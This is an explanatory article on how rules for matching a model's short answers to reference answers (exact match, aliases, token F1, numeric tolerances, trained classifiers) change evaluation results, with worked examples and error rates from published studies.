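# How the rule for matching answers changes the conclusions of AI model evaluations

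## What counts as the same answer, and where an evaluation has to decide it

Many tests of language models use questions with short free-text answers, such as a name, a date, a number or a phrase. The people who build the test write one or more answers they consider correct (the reference answers), and the model produces its own (the candidate answer). The answer-equivalence rule, or the rule for short, is the procedure that decides whether the two count as the same. The simplest rule, exact match, accepts a candidate only if it is identical to a reference after light cleaning, such as lower-casing and stripping punctuation. Other rules add a list of aliases to the references, measure how many words the two answers share (token F1, a score from 0 to 1), or prompt a second language model for a verdict (a model judge).

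Researchers have not settled on one matching rule. Ilia and Aziz (2026), in *A Tale of Two Error Categories*, reviewed 67 papers from 2020 to 2026 on measuring a model's uncertainty about its own text. Of these, 26 used model judges, 19 used word-overlap scores, 14 used exact or near-exact matching and 11 used measures of similarity in meaning, with some papers using several. Only 6 used human labels. Of the 61 papers with an automatic rule, only 14 compared it with human verdicts. Two results in that literature can therefore look comparable but use different definitions of a correct answer.

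### One question, four candidates

Natural Questions, a widely used benchmark, contains the question "Who is the Chief Executive Officer of Apple?" with the single reference answer "Timothy Donald Cook". Si, Zhao and Boyd-Graber (2021) pointed out in *What's in a Name?* that when a model trained on the benchmark answered "Tim Cook", exact match scored it as wrong. The table lists the model's answer with three invented ones and compares how three rules score them with how a reasonable reader would have judged them in 2021.

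| Candidate | Exact match | Exact match, "Tim Cook" added as alias | Token F1 | Reader in 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tim Cook | reject | accept | 0.40 | correct |
| Cook | reject | reject | 0.50 | correct, if a surname will do |
| Apple's CEO is Tim Cook | reject | reject | 0.25 | correct |
| Steve Jobs | reject | reject | 0.00 | wrong |

Exact match gives three good answers and a bad one the same score. Token F1 separates Jobs from the good answers but ranks the good answers oddly. "Cook" scores higher than "Tim Cook", the name everybody uses, because the reference doesn't contain "Tim". The full sentence scores lowest of the three because four of its five words are missing from the reference. An evaluator who accepted scores of 0.5 or higher would pass "Cook" and fail "Tim Cook", which nobody would intend.

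The reference answer in this example is also out of date. John Ternus replaced Tim Cook as Apple's chief executive on 1 September 2026, according to Xinhua's *John Ternus succeeds Tim Cook as Apple CEO* (2026). Anyone who still uses the old reference will mark the right answer wrong, and a better rule for comparing names will not help.

### Two jobs for one rule

The most obvious use of a matching rule is to compare a candidate answer with a reference and label it correct or incorrect. Accuracy is the share of answers labeled correct. Calibration, meaning how closely a model's confidence agrees with how often it is right, depends on the same labels, which is easy to forget because a calibration score seems to describe only confidence. In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026), a study of models that predict events, a model judge decides whether "the FBI" or "F.B.I." matches the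 recorded outcome "Federal Bureau of Investigation". The judge's verdicts supply the correctness labels for all the calibration experiments.

Evaluations also compare answers with each other, often without a reference answer. A researcher might sample a model ten times and measure how often it agrees with itself, take a majority vote over the samples, or check whether two different models give the same answer. Some experiments on honesty check whether a statement a model makes under pressure matches the belief it gave in a neutral setting. All of these require deciding when two strings count as the same answer. In another invented example, seven samples of "Tim Cook" and three of "Timothy Cook" are unanimous if the rule treats the two names as the same answer, and a 7–3 split if it doesn't.

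One study can need a rule for labelling answers as correct and a rule for grouping answers by meaning. Ilia and Aziz labelled one answer per question as correct or incorrect, then tested how well seven uncertainty measures predicted those labels. One of the seven, semantic entropy, works by sampling more answers, grouping them by meaning and measuring how widely they are spread across the groups. The score for semantic entropy therefore depends on both rules, and checking the labels against human judgments doesn't test the grouping.

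### Same for which question, and for whom

Whether two strings count as the same answer usually depends on the question. *Tomayto, Tomahto. Beyond Token-level Answer Equivalence for Question Answering Evaluation* (Bulian, Buck and colleagues, 2022) collects examples from SQuAD, a benchmark whose answers are spans of Wikipedia text. "Secondary school" can replace "secondary school teachers" when the question asks which types of teachers are retiring the most, because the question already mentions teachers. If the question were about schools, the two answers would differ. Sometimes the reader also needs the passage. "Queen Bees" matches "women" only for someone who has read the passage, in which Nikola Tesla uses the phrase as a metaphor. Such cases are uncommon. In a random sample of a hundred examples, 2–3% needed a closer look at the passage.

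Whether two answers match can also depend on when the question is asked. "February 2022" and "4 months ago" are equivalent answers to "When were the last Olympics?" only in June 2022.

Whether two answers count as the same also depends on the purpose of the comparison. The judge prompt for science olympiad problems in *Reliable Chain-of-Thought via Prefix Consistency* (2026) accepts 6.69 for 6.7, along with equivalent algebraic expressions, converted units and alternative names for a compound. That is sensible for marking an olympiad, but in a test of whether a model can copy a reading off an instrument, the same tolerance would hide the errors the test is meant to find. Similarly, *Evaluating Open-Domain Question Answering in the Era of Large Language Models* (Kamalloo, Dziri and colleagues, 2023) accepts both "1960" and "July 4, 1960" as answers to when the 50th star joined the United States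 flag. Someone checking a model for self-contradiction should treat these answers as consistent, but someone measuring how much two models know in common might well want to keep them apart.

### A definition that runs one way

Bulian and colleagues turned this into a definition. Fix a question and the passage that contains the answers. A second answer is then good in place of a first if it meets two conditions:

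- (i) it contains at least the relevant information that the first contains, and omits none of it;
- (ii) it adds nothing misleading, and no excessive superfluous information, that the first did not have.

A candidate answer passes if it is equivalent to the reference or better. For the SQuAD question of why Warsaw's flora is so rich in species, the reference is the single word "location". A candidate that describes the city's location in the border region of several big floral regions passes because it adds relevant detail. If the longer answer were the reference, "location" would fail because it omits that detail.

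Mathematicians use "equivalence relation" in a stricter sense, for a relation that is reflexive (every answer is equivalent to itself), symmetric (if *a* is equivalent to *b*, then *b* is equivalent to *a*) and transitive (if *a* is equivalent to *b* and *b* to *c*, then *a* is equivalent to *c*). A relation with all three properties divides answers into groups that don't overlap. The Bulian relation is reflexive but, by design, not symmetric. It may also fail to be transitive, because small permissible additions can add up to an excessive one.

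An asymmetric rule seems right for comparing a candidate with a reference, because the reference sets the standard and a candidate that improves on it deserves credit. The classifier that Bulian and colleagues trained on their human ratings agreed with raters on 89.7% of test pairs, compared with 84.6% for a symmetrised version. When an evaluator compares two answers with each other, neither is the standard, so the verdict on "location" and its longer version depends on which comes first. List order should not decide the verdict, but an evaluator can defensibly require the relation to hold in both directions, which separates more answers, or in either direction, which merges more.

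### False rejections and false acceptances

A matching rule has two error rates: the false rejection rate, *r*, is the share of truly matching answers that it rejects, and the false acceptance rate, *f*, is the share of truly non-matching answers that it accepts. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (Feng, Zhang and Chen, 2026) gives counts for 141 answers by two language models that human annotators had judged correct or incorrect. Containment, in the lower row, is a rule that accepts any candidate answer that contains a reference answer.

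| Rule | Of 115 correct answers, rejects | *r* | Of 26 wrong answers, accepts | *f* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 48 | 42% | 0 | 0% |
| Containment | 19 | 17% | 2 | 8% |

Loosening the rule made it accept 29 more correct answers and 2 more wrong ones. Whether that is an improvement depends on what the labels are for. The two rates also have different denominators. The one for *f* is only 26, and 2 out of 26 is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 2% to 24%. When a model is mostly right, an evaluator has few wrong answers for estimating how often the rule accepts them.

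"Truly" can mean agreement with the reference or agreement with the facts. Feng and colleagues' annotators judged whether an answer was factually correct, so the 48 rejections mix two different failures. Sometimes the candidate meant the same as a reference and exact match missed it. In other cases the reference list was incomplete or partly wrong, and no comparison with it could have given the right verdict. For example, in a separate sample from the same study, a system asked for the largest city in Ohio correctly answered Columbus, but the references name Cleveland, which used to be the largest. Rejecting Columbus is correct as a comparison with the references but wrong as a judgement of fact. The researchers estimate that in the older answer set behind that sample, about 30% of the answers labelled incorrect are factually correct, and about 4% of those labelled correct are not. Anyone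 quoting *r* and *f* should therefore say which standard they used.

### Four statistics

A handful of summary numbers recur in work on this subject, and most of them take the rule's labels as input.

AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer gets higher confidence than a randomly chosen incorrect one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation. In an invented example, a model gives confidences of 0.9 and 0.6 to two correct answers, and 0.7 and 0.2 to two wrong ones. Three of the four correct–wrong pairs are in the right order, so AUROC is 0.75. If the matching rule wrongly rejects the answer at 0.9, AUROC falls to 0.33 even though the model and its confidences haven't changed, because the one answer still marked correct has higher confidence than only one of the three marked wrong.

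Calibration error is the gap between stated confidence and the share of answers that are right, usually averaged over bands of confidence. For example, if a model states 80% confidence in each of 100 answers and the matching rule accepts 60, the gap is 20 points. If the rule had wrongly rejected 20 correct answers, it would account for the whole gap. Some researchers prefer the Brier score, the mean squared difference between the confidence and a label of 1 for right or 0 for wrong.

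Cohen's kappa measures agreement between two raters beyond what chance would produce, calculated as (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement). In *SciEGQA* (2025), a dataset of questions about scientific documents, human verdicts agreed with the majority vote of five model judges on 184 of 200 answers, or 92%, and kappa was 0.802. These figures imply that chance alone would have produced about 60% agreement, so the observed agreement was about four fifths of the way from chance to perfect agreement. Krippendorff's alpha is a similar measure for several raters or graded ratings.

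Rank correlation compares two orderings of the same models. Kendall's τ is the number of pairs of models that both orderings rank in the same order, minus the number they rank in opposite order, divided by the total number of pairs. Kamalloo and colleagues ranked twelve question-answering systems from 2022 and earlier. Compared with the human ranking, the exact-match ranking had a τ of 0.23 and a model judge's ranking had a τ of 0.75. Twelve systems make 66 pairs, so a τ of 0.23 means that, ignoring ties, exact match ranked roughly 25 pairs in the opposite order from the human ranking.

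### People disagree too

All of these error rates treat a human verdict as the truth. Human verdicts are better than the alternatives, but people don't always agree on them. *Building a Question Answering Test Collection*, by Voorhees and Tice, reports that assessors already had "legitimate differences of opinions" over whether a response answered its question at TREC-8, the first large-scale evaluation of general question-answering systems. They differed over how precise a name or a date has to be and what context to assume, according to NIST's summary slide *QA Judgments*.

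In a study by Kamalloo and colleagues, two annotators who were free to use a search engine judged 1,490 answers and disagreed on 202 of them (13.6%). Most of the disagreements came from questions that were ambiguous (the corporate tax rate in Great Britain), required a list (who dies in *The Lost City of Z*) or depended on the date (the latest series of *Keeping Up with the Kardashians*). The disagreement seems to come more from the questions than from the annotators, since it was 8.0% on another benchmark whose curators had already removed ambiguous and outdated questions.

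Some disagreement remains even after cleaning. Si and colleagues could not agree whether "Rufus" correctly answers the question of who sang "Tell Me Something Good". The reference answer is "Rufus and Chaka Khan", and Chaka Khan was the band's vocalist. Ratings can vary widely when the material is more subjective. For *ORCA*, Sedláček, Barahona and colleagues (2025) had people rate, from 1 to 5, answers to questions about audio clips. One answer about what made a piece of music funny received a 1, two 3s and a 5. Agreement between raters (alpha) was 0.82 on the questions they kept and 0.59 on those that reviewers had thrown out as flawed.

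Agreement between human annotators has not changed much with newer answers from language models. Ilia and Aziz report a kappa of 0.88 between two annotators on plain trivia questions and 0.75 on deliberately ambiguous ones. Feng and colleagues' annotators differed on 44 of 400 answers, with a kappa of 0.74. Kappa was only 0.50 on the part of the sample where the researchers' own grader and at least one conventional model judge had disagreed, compared with 0.85 on the randomly drawn remainder. Human verdicts are least dependable on the answers that determine which of two rules is better, and a rule that matches a single annotator about 90% of the time does roughly as well as a second annotator would.

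Disagreement between annotators can affect comparisons between systems less than it affects absolute figures. According to NIST's slide, the ranking of systems at TREC-8 stayed stable despite the assessors' differences. Feng and colleagues settled all 44 disputes first in favour of one annotator and then in favour of the other. Their grader's average error rose from 0.077 with the adjudicated labels to 0.101 and 0.085 respectively, but remained lower than that of the best conventional judge, which was 0.126 and 0.128.

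## Matching by string, alias list, word overlap and number

A fixed rule returns the same verdict on the same two strings every time and takes almost no compute to run, and anyone who doubts a verdict can read the code. Its mistakes are just as consistent. A rule that doesn't match "180 minutes" to "3 hours" will make that mistake for every model that tends to answer in minutes, so a bigger test set doesn't remove the error.

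### Exact match and its cleaning steps

Before checking for an exact match, evaluations usually clean the answers in steps like those in *s3* (2025), a paper on training search agents: convert to lower case, delete punctuation, delete the articles "a", "an" and "the", and tidy the spaces. The differences this removes almost never matter, but when they do, even exact match, the strictest rule in common use, can accept a wrong answer. In two invented examples, "Hepatitis A" becomes "hepatitis" because the "A" is deleted as an article, and 9.35 and 93.5 both become 935.

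Rejecting right answers is a much bigger problem. In one of the SQuAD examples that Bulian and colleagues collected, the question is whose army liberated Warsaw in 1806, and "Napoleon" fails against the reference "Napoleon's". In another, "He never graduated from the university" fails against "no". Ho, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Reassessing Extractive QA Datasets at Scale*, give the example of "93.5%" failing against "93.5". They judged 1,288 answers by hand, from eight open models released in 2023 and 2024, and correlated their verdicts with the automatic ones. The average correlation for exact match was 0.22, where 1 would be perfect agreement and 0 no relation. Researchers adopted exact match for reading-comprehension systems, whose answers tended to look like the references because they were copied from a passage. Chat models write answers in their own words and add a unit or a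 few words of context.

### Containment and patterns

Containment handles the added words by accepting any candidate that includes the reference. With the reference "Einstein", *s3* accepts "Albert Einstein was the scientist who developed the theory of relativity", which exact match rejects. The code compares whole words, so it doesn't find "25" inside "1925" as a character-by-character search would, but it still finds "York" in "New York".

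How well containment matching works depends mostly on how the models write. *Injecting Falsehoods* (2025), a study of attacks on factual recall, reports that a hand check of 200 containment verdicts found no errors. That result is compatible with a true error rate of just under 2%, which is still very good. The models followed instructions to answer with only the entity, and their wrong answers usually gave a completely different entity, such as Birmingham instead of York for Judi Dench's birthplace.

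Containment is more likely to give the wrong result on longer answers, because an answer can contain a string without asserting it. "She was not born in York" contains "York", and so does "York, Leeds or Birmingham". A response that discusses every option in a multiple-choice question will contain the right one whatever it concludes, and *s3* drops containment for a medical benchmark made up mostly of such questions. Containment also ignores the text around the match. *How Correct Is Your Answer?* (2026) separates right answers with valid elaboration from right answers with invented detail, but containment gives both full marks, so its labels can't be used to count hallucinations.

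Searching only the beginning of the response is a partial remedy. *Knowledge Extraction on Semi-Structured Content* (2025) requires the reference to appear in the first 50 tokens (words or pieces of words). Scores were generally lower than a model judge's, but comparisons between systems led to the same conclusions.

Containment still rejects correct answers whose wording differs from the reference. *LLM-as-a-qualitative-judge* (2025), a study of automated error analysis, lists answers that failed because the model inflected a word to fit the sentence, or because it transliterated a name into Cyrillic or worded a date differently from the reference. The first two rarely come up in English tests, so the error rate of containment measured in English may be far too low for Russian.

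Some evaluators also run the check backwards and accept a candidate that appears inside the reference. If the reference is "Timothy Donald Cook", this accepts "Cook", as most people would want, but also "Donald". *Beyond Math and Code* (2026), which proposes a training method for factual question answering, reports results without the backward check on 35,821 trivia questions. Removing the check lowered accuracy by 0.31 points for a small Llama model trained with the new method, by 1.24 points with a rival method and by 1.48 points for the baseline labelled "Raw". The new method's lead over the baseline therefore grew by 1.17 points.

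A regular expression, a pattern that describes a set of strings, can replace the reference answer. Voorhees and Tice suggested string patterns for the early TREC evaluations, but warned that a program can't easily tell whether a difference between two strings matters. A pattern for Apple's former chief executive might make "Timothy", "Tim" and "Donald" all optional before "Cook". Patterns are more precise than containment and just as transparent, but someone has to write one for each question and anticipate the forms answers will take.

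### Alias lists

An alias list takes those alternative forms from a database instead. Si and colleagues looked up each reference in Freebase, a large database of entities that has since closed, and added every alias they found. For "Sun Life Stadium", for instance, they added "Joe Robbie Stadium", "Pro Player Park" and several more. For TriviaQA, they used Wikipedia aliases that the benchmark's creators had already published. A candidate passes if it exactly matches anything in the enlarged set. The scores below are for a BERT-based system from 2021. The last column shows how the researchers judged 50 answers per dataset that failed without the aliases but passed with them.

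| Dataset | Exact match, original references | Exact match, with aliases | Share of references with aliases | Newly accepted answers judged correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 49.9 | 54.7 | 88% | 50 of 50 |
| Natural Questions | 34.9 | 36.4 | 72% | 48 of 50 |
| SQuAD | 18.9 | 19.6 | 32% | 47 of 50 |

The gain from adding aliases depends on the kind of answer and on where the aliases come from. In TriviaQA, 93% of the answers are named entities, which have aliases, while many SQuAD answers are phrases, which don't. In a separate comparison on TriviaQA, exact match rose from 49.3 to 54.1 with Wikipedia aliases but only to 51.8 with Freebase aliases, mainly because more of the answers matched a Wikipedia title. A score reported as "exact match with aliases" is therefore ambiguous unless the evaluator names the alias list.

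Of the 150 newly accepted answers, 145 were correct, two were wrong, two were debatable and one belonged to an invalid question. The longer list seems to have added few false acceptances, but these counts don't include the correct answers it still rejected.

The same aliases did much worse at another job. Si and colleagues also used them to find training passages, by searching for any passage that contained an alias, and on SQuAD 16 of the 50 passages they checked were wrong. They sort the errors into three kinds:

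- The database treats two different things as one. For a question about the French city where a torch relay started, "France" appears as an alias of "Paris".
- The alias turns up in an unrelated sense. "III" is a fair alias of "3", but the passage was about a classification called "the APG III system".
- The question asks for one particular name. Everton's semi-official nickname is "the people's club", and the list offers "Everton F. C." as an equivalent.

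The gap probably arose because a string search picked the training passages, whereas a trained reader picked the test answers, and a trained reader rarely answers "France" when the question asks for a city. The false acceptance rate of an alias list therefore depends on what the models tend to answer. A model that often repeats the subject of the question would get undeserved credit on the nickname questions. These are fairly common in SQuAD because its questions are based on Wikipedia paragraphs, and an article's opening paragraph often lists an entity's other names.

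### Token F1

Token F1 gives up on identity and counts shared words. If the candidate has *m* words, the reference *n*, and they share *s*, then precision is *s/m*, recall is *s/n*, and their harmonic mean is

F1 = 2*s* / (*m* + *n*).

With several references, the highest score counts.

One SQuAD question asks what people commonly believe about the relationship between NP and co-NP, two classes of computational problems. The reference answer is "NP is not equal to co-NP". The candidate answer, "P is not equal to NP", is wrong because it states a different conjecture. Each answer has six words, and they share five ("is", "not", "equal", "to" and "NP"), so F1 is 10/12, or 0.83. Bulian and colleagues report 0.84. If the code splits words at hyphens, the reference has seven words and the score drops to 0.77, so how a program splits text into words is also part of the matching rule.

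The table sets this case beside others from the same collection.

| Reference | Candidate | Token F1 | Human verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| NP is not equal to co-NP | P is not equal to NP | 0.83 | wrong |
| secondary school teachers | secondary school | 0.80 | equivalent, given the question |
| Big O notation | O notation | 0.80 | not equivalent |
| infrequent rain | rain | 0.67 | wrong |
| location | the location of Warsaw within the border region of several big floral regions | 0.14 | better than the reference |
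| 50–140 cm | 0.5–1.4 m | 0.00 | equivalent |

No cut-off can separate the pairs that should pass from those that should fail. Of the two pairs that score 0.80, one should pass and the other should fail. The bottom two pairs should both pass, but they score lower than "rain", which should fail.

An answer with an F1 score of 0.6 also isn't necessarily twice as correct as one with a score of 0.3. Bulian and colleagues found that raters accepted a sizeable share of the answers in every F1 band above zero. F1 measures what fraction of the words two answers share, but some words matter more to the meaning than others. In the table, leaving out "infrequent" reverses the answer, while leaving out "teachers" doesn't change its meaning.

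The average score over a whole test can still be close to human judgement when the scores for individual answers are wrong. For three SQuAD systems from 2016 to 2020, mean F1 was 80.8, 94.2 and 95.0, and humans judged 83.3%, 96.7% and 96.8% of the answers right. Undeserved partial credit for wrong answers makes up for some of the credit that right answers lose. Calibration and AUROC need a label for each answer, so the errors can't cancel in this way.

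### Cut-offs, and ROUGE-L

An evaluator turns F1 into labels by picking a cut-off, typically 0.5. On Bulian and colleagues' test pairs, that cut-off agreed with the human ratings 76.0% of the time, and tuning it on training data raised agreement to 82.9%. The training and test data both came from SQuAD, however, so the gain may not carry over to other datasets.

The formula suggests why a cut-off tuned in one setting works poorly in another. Suppose the reference is one word and the candidate is a correct answer of *m* words that includes it. F1 is then 2/(*m* + 1), which falls below 0.5 once the answer reaches four words. Now suppose the reference is a ten-word sentence and the candidate copies it but leaves out the word "not". F1 is 18/19, or 0.95. Short references therefore need a low cut-off when models give long answers, while long references need a very high one, and even that may not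 work. The number of references matters as well. On SQuAD, scoring against all the references (three on average) instead of one raised mean F1 by about 7.5 points for each of the three systems, so a cut-off chosen with several references is too strict on a benchmark that has one. Ho and colleagues, whose models were wordier, got the best correlation with human verdicts (0.45) at the lowest cut-off they tried, 0.3. The correlation fell to 0.40 at a cut-off of 0.5 and 0.24 at 0.8.

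ROUGE-L, which comes from research on summarisation, works similarly but takes account of word order. It counts the longest sequence of words that occurs in both answers in the same order, with gaps allowed, rather than all shared words. For the NP pair that sequence is "is not equal to", four words out of six, so the score is 0.67. This is lower than the token F1 but still well above a pass threshold of 0.5. Taking account of order can also lower the score for equivalent answers. "Chaka Khan and Rufus" has a token F1 of 1 against "Rufus and Chaka Khan" but a ROUGE-L of only 0.5.

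*BERT-as-a-Judge* by Gisserot-Boukhlef, Boizard and colleagues (2026) tested 36 newer open models on 15 tasks, using ROUGE-L to score four reading benchmarks. A large language model supplied the correctness labels, and human annotators agreed with it on 97.5% of a sample. The ROUGE-L procedure agreed with the labels on 67% to 77% of answers, depending on the benchmark. With ROUGE-L scoring, Google's Gemma-3 27B lost 28.7 points of accuracy on these benchmarks, even though it almost always followed the required answer format. According to the researchers, such losses often come from correct but overly wordy answers.

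### Numbers, units and formulas

Word overlap is unreliable for quantities, since "0.5–1.4 m" and "50–140 cm" are the same range but have no word in common. Evaluators therefore parse the numbers and compare their values, and must decide how large a difference to accept.

A relative tolerance accepts a candidate within some percentage of the reference. This suits measurements, but the allowed error grows with the reference. Xin (2026), in *Where the Verifier Fails*, tested four mathematics checkers by adding or subtracting one from whole-number answers. Three rejected every altered answer. The fourth, which uses a relative tolerance of 0.0001, rejected all of them below 10,000 and accepted all of them from 10,000 up, where an error of one is within tolerance. Its overall false acceptance rate on this test was 16%, which mainly reflects how many large numbers the test contained. Relative tolerance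 is even less suitable for dates, since a tolerance of 1%, which is reasonable for a physics problem, would accept 2006 for 2026.

A similar error appears in *Self-Supervised Scaling of Terminal Environments for Scientific Domains* (2026), which checks the output of scientific computing tasks. In an audit of 1,200 outputs, the checker accepted 3 of 800 invalid ones, two of which were circuit values one unit off but within the relative tolerance. It rejected 6 of 400 valid ones. All six described the right three-dimensional surface but divided it into a different mesh, which is another form of the alias problem. These error rates are very low, and most of the outputs had a strict structure.

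To match answers given in different units, a checker needs a conversion table and sometimes the question as well. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives two examples of matches that rule-based checkers tend to miss, "3 hours" for "180 minutes" and 0.5π for 90°. The second is correct only if the problem concerns angles.

For formulas, the usual method is symbolic equality. The checker parses both answers as algebra and tests whether their difference simplifies to zero. This correctly accepts 12/36 for 1/3, but it can also accept wrong answers when the question requires a particular form. If the task is to factorise *x*² − 1 and the model returns *x*² − 1 unchanged, the checker marks it correct because it equals (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1).

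All this depends on the parser. The *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) found that one popular checker dropped the exponent when it read *a*², so it treated *a* and *a*² as the same, and that another sometimes stalled. Crashes need their own column in the results, as Xin argues. One of the four checkers returned no verdict on 12.7% of harmless rewrites of correct answers and accepted all the rest. Counting a crash as "incorrect" turns those failures into false rejections, and on wrong answers the same crashes would make the checker look stricter than it is.

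### Extraction, the hidden half of the rule

Before comparing answers, a program has to extract the answer from the response. Papers often describe the comparison but give little detail about extraction, although it can matter more. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, reports that extraction alone can shift scores on MATH, a standard set of competition problems, by up to 10 points.

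Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues measured the points lost when extraction failed separately from those lost after it succeeded. They told every model to end with "Final answer:" followed by its answer, which they extracted with a regular expression. The largest Llama-3 model lost 30.4 points on mathematics, 29.0 of them because the expression couldn't find the answer, so a better expression would recover most of the loss. It would barely help Qwen-3 32B, which lost 23.8 points on multiple-choice questions, 23.3 of them after extraction had succeeded.

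Evaluators also have to choose how to score a response when extraction fails. *ABCD* (2026), a study of multiple-choice evaluation, tries four expressions in order, takes the last match of the first one that succeeds, and picks a random option if none does. Its benchmark, MMLU-Pro, has up to ten options, so a random pick is right about one time in ten. A model with 60% unreadable answers would gain about 6 points by luck, while code that marks unreadable answers wrong would give it none. Taking the last match is usually sensible because models revise their answers, but it selects the wrong option if a response ends with something like "a common mistake is to think the answer is C".

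### How often mathematics checkers reject correct answers

Developers also use these checkers to reward models during training, so there are now quite a few measurements of their errors. The table lists results from 2025 and 2026.

| Source | What the checkers faced | Who or what decided correctness | Correct answers rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | one reasoning model's answers on four mathematics datasets, three checkers | GPT-4o | 14% on average, up to 22% on the hardest set |
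| Xu, Li and colleagues (2025), *TinyV* | a smaller reasoning model's answers to a large mixed set of problems | two language models, both agreeing | at least about 10% |
| *General-Reasoner* (2025) | answers from many subjects, one checker | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 78% |
| Xin | artificial rewrites of reference answers, four checkers | mathematics, by construction | 5% to 46% |

Xu and colleagues report that 38.5% of 226,000 rejected answers were correct, though their abstract misstates this as a share of all responses. The false rejection rate is the share of all correct answers that the checker rejected. With four responses to each of roughly 250,000 problems, the checker can't have accepted many more than 774,000, so the 87,000 correct answers it rejected were at least about 10% of all the correct ones. The rate is higher if many responses had no readable answer, because the researchers left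 those out.

The 78% is so high because the questions go well beyond mathematics. Lists and free text caused the most trouble, but even on multiple-choice questions the checker could miss a correct answer that gave the option's text instead of its letter. Huang and colleagues found a similar drop in general science, where one checker recognised only 47% of correct answers. The 78% also depends on Gemini's judgments of which answers are correct, so the true figure is lower if Gemini accepted too many wrong answers.

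Xin's rates come from stress tests, so they are weak evidence of how often a real model's answers would make the checkers fail, but they do show what causes the failures. For the default setting of Math-Verify, a widely used library, whitespace and punctuation caused 93% of the failures. A full stop after the answer was often enough to cause one. Two settings of the library disagreed on half of the pairs, so writing only "we used Math-Verify" doesn't specify the matching rule. An evaluator can fix most of these problems in an afternoon by stripping stray punctuation before the comparison.

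Huang and colleagues found that a rule-based checker missed more correct answers from stronger reasoning models than from weaker ones. They attribute this to hard problems that only the stronger models solve and whose answers the rules can't handle.

All three of these checkers that Huang and colleagues tested had a precision above 99%, meaning that fewer than 1% of the answers they accepted were wrong. A checker with high precision can still have a much higher false acceptance rate, which is the share of wrong answers that it accepts. For example, if a model gets 900 of 1,000 questions right, and the checker accepts 774 of the right answers and 7 of the 100 wrong ones, its precision is 99.1% but its false acceptance rate is 7%.

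### Where a fixed rule is the better choice

If each question has an answer with essentially one written form, and the prompt gets models to use it, a looser rule has little to add and brings errors of its own. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *ReCoQA*, built a benchmark of 29,270 questions about Chinese property, such as which shopping centre is nearest to a given housing estate or how many estates in a district meet some condition. The answers come from databases and map services. For four models they compared exact match with a model judge, GPT-OSS-120B:

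| Model | Exact match | Model judge | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 69.89% | 69.92% | +0.03 |
| Qwen3-8B | 67.07% | 66.84% | −0.23 |
| Qwen3-30B A3B | 82.60% | 82.29% | −0.31 |
| GLM4.5-Air | 73.36% | 73.09% | −0.27 |

The test set contains a tenth of the questions, so the largest gap is a net difference of about nine answers. Zhang and colleagues examined the disagreements and attribute them to errors by the judge. It rejected correct lists because the items were in a different order, and for "how many" questions it accepted answers that listed the items without giving a number. They conclude that exact match is the more reliable rule for this benchmark.

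That seems right, with two reservations. First, the judge was too strict on one type of question and too lenient on another, so a net difference can hide disagreements that cancel. The paper supports its diagnosis with example cases but doesn't count each rule's errors against human labels. Second, order sometimes matters. It doesn't in a list of nearby schools, but some ReCoQA questions ask for the distances from an estate to three named shopping centres, and one model gave the right three numbers with two swapped, which is a wrong answer. A fixed rule can handle both cases if its writer marks whether order counts for each type of question.

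Fixed rules are also the natural choice when the evaluator wants to test an answer's exact form, as with a part number or a line of code.

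## Matching by trained classifier or model judge

Whether two answers match can depend on the question: "secondary school" and "secondary school teachers" match for some questions and not for others. A fixed rule can't take the question into account unless someone writes code for it, and writing code for every such pair is impractical. Evaluators who need this kind of judgement either train a small classifier on human verdicts or prompt a general-purpose language model to judge whether the answers match.

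### A classifier trained on human verdicts

BEM (BERT matching) is the classifier that Bulian and colleagues trained on their ratings of SQuAD answers. It is built on BERT, a small language model from 2018 better suited to labelling text than to writing it.

The researchers needed training examples with the kinds of wrong and nearly right answers that real systems give. A system that had already seen the SQuAD training questions would probably have repeated the reference answers, so they split the questions into five parts and trained five systems, each of which answered the one part it hadn't seen. Human raters judged every answer that didn't match its reference, which gave 9,090 training examples.

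Raters saw the question, the passage, the reference and the candidate. They first judged whether the candidate was a completely different answer. If it wasn't, they judged whether it met the two conditions that define a good replacement for the reference. A pair counts as equivalent if a rater answered no to the first question and yes to the second. The researchers left the word "equivalent" out of the questions because they expected raters to interpret it in different ways.

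BEM takes the candidate, the reference and the question as one string and returns a score. The evaluator accepts the candidate if the score reaches a cut-off such as 0.5. On answers from XLNet, one of the tested systems, a version given only the two answers agreed with the raters on 89.3% of pairs. Adding the question raised this to 90.7%, but also adding the passage lowered it to 89.5%. The researchers suspect that too few training examples depended on the passage, which is long and mostly irrelevant. Two human raters agreed with each other on about 92% of pairs, so a second person would have done only slightly better than BEM.

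These pairs are hard because Bulian and colleagues had already removed every answer that matched a reference exactly. Exact match therefore rejects all of them, which is correct for 54.7% of the test set. BERTScore, which compares numerical representations of the words in the two answers, is correct for 70.3%, and BEM for 89.7%. When the researchers put the exact matches back and scored three whole systems, BEM's accuracy figures were within 1.4 points of the human ones.

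BEM also transfers fairly well. On 300 answers to Natural Questions, again excluding exact matches, it agreed with the researchers' own verdicts 87% of the time. Its main weakness is that its training data contained few examples of invented details, because SQuAD systems copy their answers from a passage. In a small experiment with models that write their own answers, it generally accepted a candidate that added a middle name or a more precise date, whether or not anything supported the addition.

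### Quiz-contest rules as a classifier

Organisers of quiz contests have spent decades deciding which answers to accept, often with parents as volunteer judges and losing teams ready to complain. Li, Mondal and colleagues (2024), in *PEDANTS*, turned their rules into a matcher. They started from the rulebooks of National Academic Quiz Tournaments, an American contest organiser, and the television quiz *Jeopardy!*, along with the rules of a machine question-answering competition. They then studied 200 answers on which BEM and human raters disagreed, kept the rules that explained the human verdicts, and dropped those about spoken play, such as how to treat a mispronunciation. Seven rules remained:

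1. Accept widely known aliases.
2. Require exact dates and numbers, unless the question asks for an approximation.
3. Accept less detail if the essential information is there.
4. Accept more detail if it contradicts neither the question nor the reference.
5. Don't accept an answer just because it shares many words with the reference.
6. Reject irrelevant or inaccurate descriptions.
7. Accept a correct answer that is missing from the reference list.

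The rules can conflict. If the reference answer for when Joe Biden became president is "Jan 20, 2021", the answer "2021" passes under a rule that accepts less detail but fails under one that rejects inexact dates. The matcher therefore has to determine which rule applies.

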